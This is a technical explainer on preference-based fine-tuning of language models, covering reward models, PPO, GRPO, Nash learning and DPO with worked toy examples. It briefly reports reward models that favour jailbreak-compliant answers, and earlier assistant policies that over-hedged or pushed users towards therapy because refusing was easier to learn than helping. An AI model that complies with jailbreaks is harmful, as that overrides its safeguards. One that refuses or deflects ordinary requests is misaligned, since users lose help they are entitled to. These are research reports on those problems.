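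*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a single answer to maximising expected reward. The KL penalty only opposes this pressure, so developers have to tune β with care. This account is closer to the practical situation than the claim in some papers that the penalty guarantees against such collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with a positive penalty, every answer the reference model can give keeps some probability, but that probability can be tiny. In the toy example at β = 0.1, A keeps a probability of five in a billion.

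Tuning β does not restore variety that the reference model lacks. Two answers with equal rewards keep their old ratio at every value of β. If a maths problem has two correct solutions with equal rewards and the reference model gives one of them a hundred times as often, so will the trained policy. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) identifies equal rewards and a weak penalty as common conditions under which the target distribution itself concentrates on few answers. A better optimiser would only bring the trained policy closer to that narrow target.

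Xiao and colleagues object to the reference model's influence for a related reason. If the reference model gives the two answers in the 51–49 example probabilities of 80% and 20%, the policy with β = 1 gives the first answer 81% of the time, even with a perfect reward model. They replace the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability widely, which makes the best policy proportional to exp(r). In the toy example, the resulting probabilities are (0.090, 0.245, 0.665), so C makes up 73% of the answers that are either B or C, exactly the share of people who prefer C to B. Because this target does not depend on the reference model, it would also give probability to gibberish, so they restrict it to text that resembles natural language. On Llama-2-7B, the divergence between the policy and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 with standard RLHF to 1.57.

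Matching people's preferences in this way is suitable for suggesting a drink or a film, but not for answering factual questions. If 60% of raters pick the correct answer, the model would give the wrong one 40% of the time.

### When preferences form a cycle

So far we have taken the reward as given, with one true score for each answer. Suppose instead that the raters fall into three equal groups. The first ranks the toy answers A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each rater's ranking is consistent, but two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

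No set of scores can represent these preferences. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the Bradley–Terry model gives A, B and C the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. With equal rewards, π* is the reference model for any β, so training leaves the policy at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

The result depends on which comparisons the developer collected. If the data contain only A against B and B against C, the model scores A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C. It then predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, when only a third do.

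### What a reward model learns from mixed raters

Cycles are a special case of a more general problem, in which choices depend on something the Bradley–Terry model cannot observe, such as who the rater is or which instructions the rater had. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, if pairs are drawn uniformly at random, the model's scores then rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of beating the alternatives. Borda count reflects how often people prefer an answer, but not how much they care.

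Their example is a chatbot that gives college admissions advice to students, most of whom come from high-income families. Suppose that mentioning Pell Grants, which are for low-income students, is worth 10 points to 20% of users and −1 point to the other 80%, who find it annoying. The average benefit is 1.2 points per user. But 80% choose the answer that doesn't mention the grants, so the reward model scores that answer 1.39 higher. With β = 0.25 and a starting policy that is equally likely to give either answer, the trained policy leaves out the grants 99.6% of the time.

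Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however much data it has. They also point out that Borda count gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. But ignoring how strongly people feel sometimes helps, because a small group with extreme feelings could control a system that weighted people by the strength of theirs.

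Different instructions can divide raters as much as different incomes do. In a public dataset from Anthropic, some raters were asked to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. One answer in each pair complied with the jailbreak. A reward model trained on the harmlessness labels preferred the compliant answer in 3.7% of pairs, one trained on the helpfulness labels in 52.4%, and one trained on both in 25.1%. They then trained a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, and judged answers by the bottom of that range to penalise those that raters would disagree about. The rate fell to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

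### How much average satisfaction can be lost

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by "distortion", which is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy that a method produces. They take the worst case over all populations, so a distortion of 2 means that the method can end up with half the achievable average utility. In their model, each person values each answer between 0 and 1 and chooses by a personal Bradley–Terry rule, in which a number s sets how reliably choices follow values. (They call it β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.) A person who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time when s = 5 and 73% of the time when s = 1.

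Some loss is unavoidable. Take s = 5 and suppose that 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while 80% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. The few who care a lot and the many who care a little almost exactly cancel out, and every comparison splits close to 50–50. No method can pick out the special answer, although its average value is 0.20 and that of the others is 0.08. In general, if each person makes one comparison and there are many answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

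(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)).

This is 2.53 for s = 5 and 1.08 for s = 1. Noisy choosers reveal more about how much they care, because they choose more reliably as the stakes rise.

RLHF does worse than this minimum. With no limit on movement from the reference model, its distortion for large s is at least about s, which is twice the minimum, and at most the square of the minimum. With a KL limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in s. In the construction that proves this, nearly all the comparisons involve an answer that the reference model almost never gives, so the reward model fits those comparisons well but misjudges the two answers that the policy can realistically choose between. If the two answers in a pair are not sampled independently, the distortion has no upper limit. DPO has the same bounds because it reaches the same policy as RLHF in this idealised setting.

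These are worst cases, and the exponential one requires comparisons between answers that look very different from the reference model's own. Developers often sample the pairs from the reference model itself. For this case, Gölz and colleagues have only the milder lower bound of about s, and they leave open how bad RLHF can get.

### Objectives built on preference probabilities

One response is to drop the reward and maximise a function of the preferences themselves. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, define a family of such objectives, called ΨPO:

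maximise E[Ψ(p(y beats y′))] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a fixed comparison model μ, p is the share of people who prefer y to y′, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) uses the same name for a family of losses in which Ψ is applied to the gap between two log-probability ratios, so the survey's formulas for Ψ cannot be used here.

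RLHF is the member of the family with Ψ(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)], the log-odds. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds of y beating y′ are r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ subtracts the same constant from every answer's reward, so the resulting objective differs from the RLHF objective only by that constant.

Log-odds give near-unanimity a lot of weight. Raising an answer's support from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. If everyone prefers C to A, the log-odds are infinite and the best policy never gives A, whatever the value of β. A small dataset can easily show unanimity by chance. When 80% of people prefer C and the dataset has three labels for the pair, all three will be for C about half the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF often avoids this problem in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which stops it from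 fitting infinite gaps. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

They propose Ψ(p) = p, which maximises the plain probability of beating an answer from μ. An answer's score then lies between 0 and 1, so the penalty keeps its force even when the labels are unanimous. (Their loss for training on pairs with this objective is identity preference optimisation, or IPO, one of the variants of DPO.)

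This objective also works when preferences form a cycle, but the policy it favours depends on the opponent. If the opponent μ is the reference model, which gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then A wins 51.7% of comparisons, B 45.0% and C 53.3%. C wins most often because it beats A, which the reference model gives most often. With a small β, the policy would move almost entirely to C, even though two thirds of people prefer B to C.

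### Nash learning

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) let the opponent change too. They train a preference model, which takes two answers together and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. They look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which is called a Nash equilibrium. In the cycle, this policy gives A, B and C a probability of one third each, as in rock-paper-scissors.

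The Nash equilibrium changes smoothly with each group's share of raters. If the three groups make up 34%, 33% and 33% of raters instead of equal shares, the equilibrium becomes (0.34, 0.32, 0.34). RLHF without a penalty would always answer A, because A now has a slightly higher Borda count than the other answers. If the extra 1% belonged to another group, RLHF would always give a different answer.

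The simplest way to look for the equilibrium is self-play. The policy produces two answers and the preference model compares them. The update then multiplies each answer's probability by exp(η × its win rate against the current policy), where η is the step size, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. In the cycle, a step with η = 1 takes the toy policy from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.508, 0.285, 0.207). As A becomes more common, C wins more often, and once C is common, B starts to win, so the policy can keep circling the equilibrium instead of settling there.

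Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, weakens the opponent by mixing the current policy with the reference model. Each update has three steps:

1. Sample one answer from the policy and one from the mixture.
2. Ask the preference model for the probability that the policy's answer wins.
3. Raise the log-probability of that answer in proportion to its win probability minus ½, minus the usual KL charge.

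When the algorithm can adjust every answer's probability directly, the policy itself provably converges to the equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty. Plain self-play usually guarantees this only for the average of all past policies, and storing many copies of a language model takes a lot of memory.

Munos and colleagues tested Nash learning on summaries of Reddit posts, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best version, whose opponent was mostly the current policy, beat an RLHF policy in 59.8% of comparisons. Plain self-play won 48.9%, and a policy trained only against the SFT model won 14.8%. They warn that this is not a fair comparison of Nash learning and RLHF, since the two relied on different learned judges and they did not tune the settings carefully. The results do show that the choice of opponent matters a great deal. Later work has concentrated on stability.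 *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses plain self-play, finds a possible limit to its stability, and embeds the updates in a more stable procedure.

The strongest argument for Nash learning is theoretical. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is the minimum possible for any reference model, any KL limit and any choice of comparison pairs. The short proof uses the fact that the Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility.

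That guarantee covers the population as a whole, so a particular group can still do badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend it to every group in a chosen list, even when groups overlap, by letting the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, turning each person's ratings into one simulated comparison for training. Average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The method requires knowing something relevant about the user, and it has not yet been tested on open-ended answers from a full-sized language model.

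### The case for keeping a scalar reward

Most objections to a single score concern a particular kind of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if disagreement is random noise that affects every answer in the same way, Bradley–Terry scores rank answers correctly by average utility, under mild conditions on the noise. The grant example does not fit this case, because opinions about one answer vary far more than opinions about the other. A scalar reward loses little when raters mostly agree on what they want and differ through inattention or close calls.

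Using a scalar also takes less computation. Ranking 16 answers takes 16 scores, while a preference model would need 120 comparisons to cover every pair and might return a cycle with no best answer. A preference model does not remove the problem of intensity either, since it learns from the same comparisons and the minimum distortion applies to Nash learning too. The theory does not determine how often real preferences over a language model's answers form cycles, so this has to be measured.

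Developers can check their own data to see whether they need to do more. In the experiment with helpfulness and harmlessness labels, the model that predicted ranges also estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the answers themselves. The estimate was 89% for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% when the two were combined. The developer knew which instructions each rater had followed, so it could have trained two reward models instead of one.

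## Reinforcement learning against a reward model

Reinforcement learning approaches the optimal policy π* through many small updates to the model's parameters, using answers that the policy writes itself.

### One training step

A single step of RLHF has five parts:

1. The policy writes one or more answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer.
3. The software subtracts the KL penalty. For one answer this is β ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], which averages out to β times the KL divergence.
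4. It computes the advantage of each answer, meaning how much better the answer did than expected.
5. It changes the policy's parameters so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose that training has already moved the toy policy from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and that β = 1. The policy now gives answer C more often than the reference model does, so a penalty of ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.92, reduces C's reward from 2 to 1.08. B's probability has not changed, so its reward stays at 1. A has become rarer, so its penalty is negative and raises its reward from 0 to 0.92. The average over the policy's answers is 1.025, and the advantages are about −0.11 for A, −0.03 for B and 0.06 for C. The policy should therefore still move a little further towards C. At π*, every answer has the same reward after the penalty (1.03 in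 this example), so all the advantages are zero and training no longer changes the policy.

### Deriving the policy gradient

The last part of the step needs a gradient, the direction in which a small change of parameters raises the expected reward fastest. A sampled answer has no derivative, since it is a discrete piece of text, but its probability does. Write R(y) for the reward after the penalty and take a single prompt. The expected reward is Σ π(y) R(y), and since ∇π = π ∇ln π,

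∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇ln π(y).

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own answers, so sampling a few of them gives an estimate. (R also depends on the policy, through the penalty, but the extra term this adds to the gradient averages to zero.) Each sampled answer contributes the direction that makes it more likely, multiplied by its reward. This estimate is the basis of REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992.

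Because probabilities sum to one, Σ π(y) ∇ln π(y) is zero. Subtracting any constant b from every reward therefore leaves the average gradient unchanged. The constant is called a baseline, and R(y) − b is called the advantage.

A good baseline makes the estimate much less noisy. Suppose the toy policy has one adjustable number per answer (a logit, which a standard formula turns into a probability) and there is no KL penalty. At the starting probabilities, the true gradient for C's logit is 0.26. An estimate from one sampled answer is right on average but has a standard deviation of 0.68. Using the average reward of 0.7 as the baseline reduces this to 0.40. If the reward model had scored the answers 100, 101 and 102, which fits the same comparisons equally well, the standard deviation without a baseline would be 41.

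The exact gradient for all three logits is (−0.35, 0.09, 0.26). One step of size 1 changes the probabilities to (0.375, 0.349, 0.276) and raises the average reward from 0.70 to 0.90.

In a real model, the update acts on each token of the answer. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 3*, from a course by the researcher Nathan Lambert, describes this in standard reinforcement learning terms: the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the reward arrives only when the answer ends. If the whole answer has a single advantage, training also discourages the good sentences in a bad answer. This mostly evens out over many samples, but it adds noise.

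### How PPO limits each update

Writing answers is slow, so developers want several updates from each batch. But after the first update, the answers come from an older version of the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* to allow several passes over the same samples, and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes PPO's aim as taking the largest possible improvement step without causing performance to collapse. PPO is simpler to implement than an older method, trust region policy optimisation, which explicitly limits the KL divergence of each update.

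For each token, PPO divides the current probability by the probability at the time of sampling. Call this ratio ρ and the token's advantage A. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. InstructGPT's developers set ε to 0.2.

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.20 when the policy wrote it. If its advantage A is positive, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.24 and is flat beyond that, so further passes stop raising it. If A is negative, they stop lowering it at 0.16. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms matters when an update has moved the probability the wrong way. If A is positive but the probability has fallen to 0.10, the unclipped term is 0.5A and the clipped term is 0.8A. PPO uses the smaller term, which still has a gradient, so the next update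 raises the probability again.

Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability past the limit, but the probability can still pass it. All tokens share the same parameters, so an update meant for one can push another past its limit. The limit also resets with each batch, so a token's probability could rise from 0.20 to almost 0.50 in five batches without the ratio ever exceeding 1.2. The KL penalty discourages this cumulative movement because it always measures from the fixed reference model.

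### The value model

PPO takes its baseline from a value model, a network that predicts the final reward from the prompt and the tokens written so far. These predictions let PPO assign different advantages to tokens in the same answer.

Suppose that answer A begins with "No", while B and C both begin with "Yes". Before the first token, the expected reward is 0.7. After "Yes" it is 1.4, because the policy then continues to B 60% of the time and to C 40% of the time. If the policy writes C, "Yes" has an advantage of 0.7 and the rest of the answer has 0.6. If it writes B, "Yes" again has 0.7, but the rest has −0.4. Training therefore makes the policy more likely to begin with "Yes" and then to continue with C's ending. Without the value model, B as a whole would have an advantage of 0.3, and training would reinforce B's ending too.

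These numbers depend on the value model's predictions being perfect. A safer calculation compares the final reward with the prediction made before each token, which for C gives 1.3 to "Yes" and 0.6 to each of the other tokens. It is right on average even if the value model is wrong, but it is noisier. PPO usually blends the two calculations using generalised advantage estimation, with a weight λ between 0 (only the first calculation) and 1 (only the second). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used 0.95, which would give "Yes" an advantage of 1.27.

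Developers train the value model alongside the policy by reducing the squared error between its predictions and the rewards that follow. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that this is hard for language models because typically only the last token receives a reward. OpenAI's researchers found that a value model sharing the policy's parameters could partly destroy the policy's abilities early in training, so they gave the value model separate parameters. They started it as a copy of the reward model, which had already learned something about quality.

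A separate value model takes a lot of memory. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the online book behind the lecture, says training can involve up to four models: the policy, the reward model, the frozen reference model and, for PPO, the value model. The policy and the value model need the most memory because training changes them. In a common set-up, a model in training takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser's running averages, while a frozen model takes two. If all four models have 7 billion parameters, they need about 252 gigabytes, and dropping the value model cuts this to 140. Processing the text takes additional memory.

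### Doing without the value model

ChatGPT was widely known to use a variant of PPO, and Lambert writes that many early projects built on PPO. Later projects replaced the value model with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt, a much simpler method.

*Back to Basics* (2024) argued for returning to REINFORCE-style training in RLHF. In the leave-one-out version, RLOO, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the others. If the toy policy writes A, A, B and C, the baseline for C is the average of 0, 0 and 1, so its advantage is 2 − 0.33, or 1.67. Leaving out an answer's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that answer, which the derivation requires. In practice this only changes the scale, because subtracting the average of all four rewards gives advantages exactly three quarters as large.

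*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which subtracts the whole group's average reward from each reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. For example, the rewards 0, 0, 1 and 2 have an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.83. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio.

| Sampled answer | Reward | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
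| A | 0 | −1.00 | −0.90 |
| A | 0 | −1.00 | −0.90 |
| B | 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| C | 2 | 1.67 | 1.51 |

For this group, the GRPO and RLOO advantages differ only by a factor of about 1.1. GRPO's division by the standard deviation matters more across prompts, because the spread of rewards can vary from one prompt to another. Rewards of 0, 0, 0.01 and 0.02 would produce the same GRPO advantages as 0, 0, 1 and 2, while the RLOO advantages would be a hundred times smaller. This helps when a reward model ranks answers correctly but spreads their scores too little. It hurts when all four answers are equally good and their scores differ only by noise, because the policy then learns from that noise as strongly as it would from real differences in quality.

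Dividing by the standard deviation also changes which prompts count most. If a program marks eight answers right or wrong and one is right, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division triples every advantage. If four are right, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division only doubles them. The division therefore gives more influence to prompts that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If all eight answers have the same mark, neither method learns anything from them. The four answers in a group from the toy policy are identical about 7% of the time.

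GRPO also handles the KL penalty differently. In the version given in DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the penalty is a separate term in the objective, outside the reward. For each answer it is

π_ref/π − ln(π_ref/π) − 1.

For the policy (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), this penalty is 0.58 for A, 0 for B and 0.32 for C. Its average over the policy's answers is 0.275 nats, the same as the true divergence, but no answer has a negative penalty. The software divides the rewards by their standard deviation but does not rescale the penalty, so the relative strength of β varies between prompts. A prompt whose answers have similar scores gets larger advantages and a relatively weaker penalty, so the policy may drift further on it.

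The *DeepSeek-V3* report attributes the choice of GRPO to the saving from not using a value model, which is typically as large as the policy. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. These results show that GRPO works without a value model, but not that it works better than PPO.

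RLOO and GRPO give every token in an answer the same advantage. In the example with "Yes" and "No", B's ending gets about 0.3, like the rest of B, whereas a good value model would give it −0.4. Both methods also need several answers per prompt, so the extra generation partly offsets the memory they save. Manning, the publisher of Lambert's chapter, says in a summary that most of the methods share the same basic structure, and that stability and final quality usually depend less on the choice of algorithm than on details such as how the software averages the loss over answers of different lengths.

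### Summaries of Reddit posts, 2020

The experiments that established RLHF for language models all used PPO. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts in under 48 tokens. The researchers collected about 65,000 comparisons in large batches and retrained between batches. They stayed in close contact with the labellers because an earlier project had produced summaries that the labellers liked but the researchers didn't.

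Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to those written by the original posters 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model did better than both. Part of its advantage came from writing longer summaries, but after correcting for length, labellers still preferred its summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time. It also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, although its own fine-tuning included no news.

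Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, and labelling the training data took thousands of hours. The researchers could not afford an equally large set of careful demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show whether imitation would have done as well on the same budget.

### InstructGPT, 2022

OpenAI then applied the method to the tasks its customers requested. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, about 40 contractors wrote example answers for SFT. They also ranked model outputs for about 33,000 prompts. PPO used a further 31,000 prompts, without human labels.

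Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it started from, in 85% of comparisons. GPT-3 does poorly without examples of what to do, so it is fairer to compare InstructGPT with a version of GPT-3 that had examples in its prompt. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to that version 71% of the time. They preferred it to the SFT model of the same size 73% of the time, which is the best measure of what the reward model and PPO added to imitation. They preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so it hadn't merely learned the tastes of the people who supplied the data.

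Training InstructGPT with PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second), compared with 4.9 for SFT and 3,640 for GPT-3's pre-training. After PPO, the model scored lower than GPT-3 on reading comprehension, translation and some other standard tests. Raising β lowered the reward a great deal without fully restoring the scores. Mixing ordinary pre-training text into the PPO updates worked better, although InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on some of the tests.

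InstructGPT's answers also hedged too much. For example, its answer to a question about what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed was that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers suspected this was because they had told labellers to reward humility. The reward model learned this preference and PPO amplified it.

### Weekly updates with fresh feedback

OpenAI had collected most of its comparisons before running PPO. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested repeated rounds of collecting comparisons and retraining in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Paid workers chatted with the latest policies and chose between two replies at each turn. About once a week, for roughly five weeks, the researchers trained new reward models and policies on all the data collected so far.

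The researchers used this cycle because reward models became less reliable at high scores, where they had seen few examples. A better policy writes answers that score in that range, and comparing those answers provides the missing examples. RLHF also makes a policy's answers less varied, so the researchers deployed several versions at once to keep the data diverse.

A controlled test supported the idea. One policy learned from about 44,000 comparisons of the original model's answers. Another learned from the same number, divided equally between the original model, best-of-n answers and the weekly policies. With all other settings the same, workers clearly preferred the second policy. The quantity of data cannot explain this preference, but the test does not separate the effect of the weekly policies from that of the best-of-n answers.

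Bai and colleagues also noticed that the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Korbak and colleagues later listed this relation as unexplained, although Bai and colleagues had suggested a reason. For small changes to the policy, the reward grows in proportion to the size of the change, while the KL divergence grows with its square. In the toy example, half a policy-gradient step gains 0.10 in reward and produces a divergence of 0.0085 nats. A full step doubles the gain to 0.20 and roughly quadruples the divergence to 0.034 nats. If this explanation is correct, most of the training stayed close enough to the starting policy for the approximation to hold.

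### Instability and sensitivity to settings

The three projects used the same algorithm with quite different settings.

| | Reddit summaries | InstructGPT | Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest policy (parameters) | 6.7 billion | 175 billion | 52 billion |
| Human judgements | About 65,000 comparisons | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers for about 33,000 prompts | About 118,000 comparisons on helpfulness and 44,000 on harmlessness |
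| β | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 1 | 1 to 4 |

All three teams used Bradley–Terry scores without rescaling them, so their values of β are roughly comparable. The largest is fifty times the smallest. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001, and their divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty typically reduced the reward by less than 0.1. They suspected that they could have done without it. PPO's small steps and the length of the run were the main limits on how far their policies moved from the initial model.

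Bai and colleagues stopped some runs early because they became unstable. Small policies were the hardest to keep stable, probably because the reward models had learned from the answers of a 52-billion-parameter model and small models write differently. More passes over each batch usually made training steadier. OpenAI found that reward models with 175 billion parameters could fit the comparisons better, but their training was less stable, which made them a poor starting point for the value model. InstructGPT therefore used reward and value models of 6 billion parameters, even for its largest policy.

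The mix of training prompts is another setting to choose. Many of Anthropic's earlier policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed even slight displeasure. The researchers concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough, because refusing is much easier to learn than answering usefully. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

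### Reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026

Reinforcement learning is no longer a small addition to pre-training. The December lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) compares the GPU-hours that developers spent on the two stages.

| Model | Pre-training (GPU-hours) | Reinforcement learning (GPU-hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 5% |
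| Beam (October 2026) | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | Over 170% |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | About 0.11 million (estimate) | About 0.44 million | About 400% |

The 320 GPU-days for Reddit summaries come to fewer than 8,000 GPU-hours. The newer figures cover reinforcement learning of every kind, including training on tasks with automatic checks, so they do not measure the GPU time needed for learning from human preferences alone. They also overstate the amount of computation, because the GPUs spend much of the time generating answers, which uses them less fully than pre-training does.

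Writing answers also makes large runs hard to organise. In the simplest arrangement, every GPU waits until the longest answer in the batch is complete. Lambert's lecture describes the alternative, asynchronous training, in which some GPUs write answers continuously while others update the policy. The GPUs writing answers receive new parameters from time to time, sometimes in the middle of an answer, so one answer can contain text from several versions of the policy. *Justifying Importance Sampling with Sliding Latest Policy Trajectories* (Tong, Li and Sheng, 2026) gives two examples of this practice: Kimi k1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and AReaL, a training system.

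The policy gradient is an average over answers the current policy would write, so estimating it with answers from an outdated policy introduces an error. A second error arises even when the parameters are up to date, because developers use one program to generate answers quickly and another to train, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token.

The standard correction is importance sampling, which multiplies each sample's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the policy being trained to its probability under the policy that generated it. The weight for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios, as the documentation of verl, an open-source training library, shows, so small errors compound. If the training program gave every token of a 1,000-token answer a probability 1% higher than the generation program did, the weight would be about 21,000.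 Real discrepancies go in both directions and partly cancel, but on long answers a few samples can still dominate an update. Truncated importance sampling, which verl includes, caps the weight, for instance at 2. This makes the gradient slightly wrong on average but far less erratic.

Lambert's lecture also covers routing replay, for models that send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. If the two programs choose different subnetworks for a token, they can give it very different probabilities, so the training program reuses the choices made during writing. Developers can also limit the age of answers, and the blog post *Is Anybody Doing Async RL Correctly?* reports that GLM-5's developers discarded answers past a certain age. It says the developers of Ring 1T, DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax M2.5 also needed their own controls to keep asynchronous training stable. Lambert thinks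 reinforcement learning at this scale is mostly a problem of engineering, stability and throughput.

Rewards can now also come from programs that check answers. Lambert's lecture lists learning from human preferences and learning from these verifiable rewards as separate parts of post-training. The same training loop can use either a reward model's score or a checker's result as the reward at the end of an answer, so a developer can combine them in one run, with a checker for mathematics and code and a reward model for tone and helpfulness. The two kinds of reward then need a common scale. If a correct proof scores 1 and a well-written letter scores 6, the letters dominate the updates under RLOO, while GRPO reduces the gap by dividing by the standard deviation. When one answer is both checked for correctness and judged on style, the developer has to decide how much weight to give style, because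 neither algorithm determines it.

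## Direct preference optimisation

Liu and colleagues call DPO a one-stage method and RLHF a two-stage method, because RLHF fits a reward model before it trains the policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They took the formula that gives the optimal policy π* for any reward and inverted it to give the reward for which a given policy is optimal.

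### Deriving the loss

The optimal policy for a reward r is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x).

Developers cannot compute Z(x) for a real prompt, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term β ln Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels:

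r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β ln[π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β ln[π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)].

The probability that people choose y_w is σ of this difference. Replacing π* with the policy π that is being trained, and taking the negative logarithm, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

−log σ(β ln[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β ln[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]).

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward, r̂(x, y) = β ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], in place of the scalar head's output.

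In the toy example with β = 1, π* gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, compared with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the reference model. The implicit rewards are therefore −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Each is 1.03 below the true reward because it omits ln Z. The implicit rewards of C and A still differ by exactly 2, as the true rewards do.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the substitution loses no generality. If the reference model gives every answer some probability, then any reward function equals the implicit reward of exactly one policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

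### What the gradient does

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β × σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) × [∇ln π(y_w|x) − ∇ln π(y_l|x)].

Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, so the first term in the square brackets raises the chosen answer's probability and the second lowers the rejected answer's. The σ factor works like the weight in reward model training. It is large for pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly and shrinks as the ranking improves.

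At the start of training the policy is a copy of the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero. Each pair has a margin of 0, a loss of 0.693 and a weight of 0.5. This holds even when the rejected answer is far more probable than the chosen one, because the margin measures only the change since the start.

Suppose an annotator prefers C to A, β is 1 and the toy policy has one adjustable logit per answer. A step of size 1 adds 0.5 to C's logit and subtracts 0.5 from A's, which changes the probabilities of A, B and C from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.325, 0.322, 0.353). The margin is now 1, the loss is 0.313 and the weight for the next step is 0.27. B becomes slightly more probable although it was not in the pair. In a real network, where all answers share the same parameters, side effects can be larger, and even the chosen answer can become less probable.

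Conflicting labels limit the margin, as they do in a reward model. If 88% of annotators choose response C over response A, the margin settles at 2, which is the true difference in reward.

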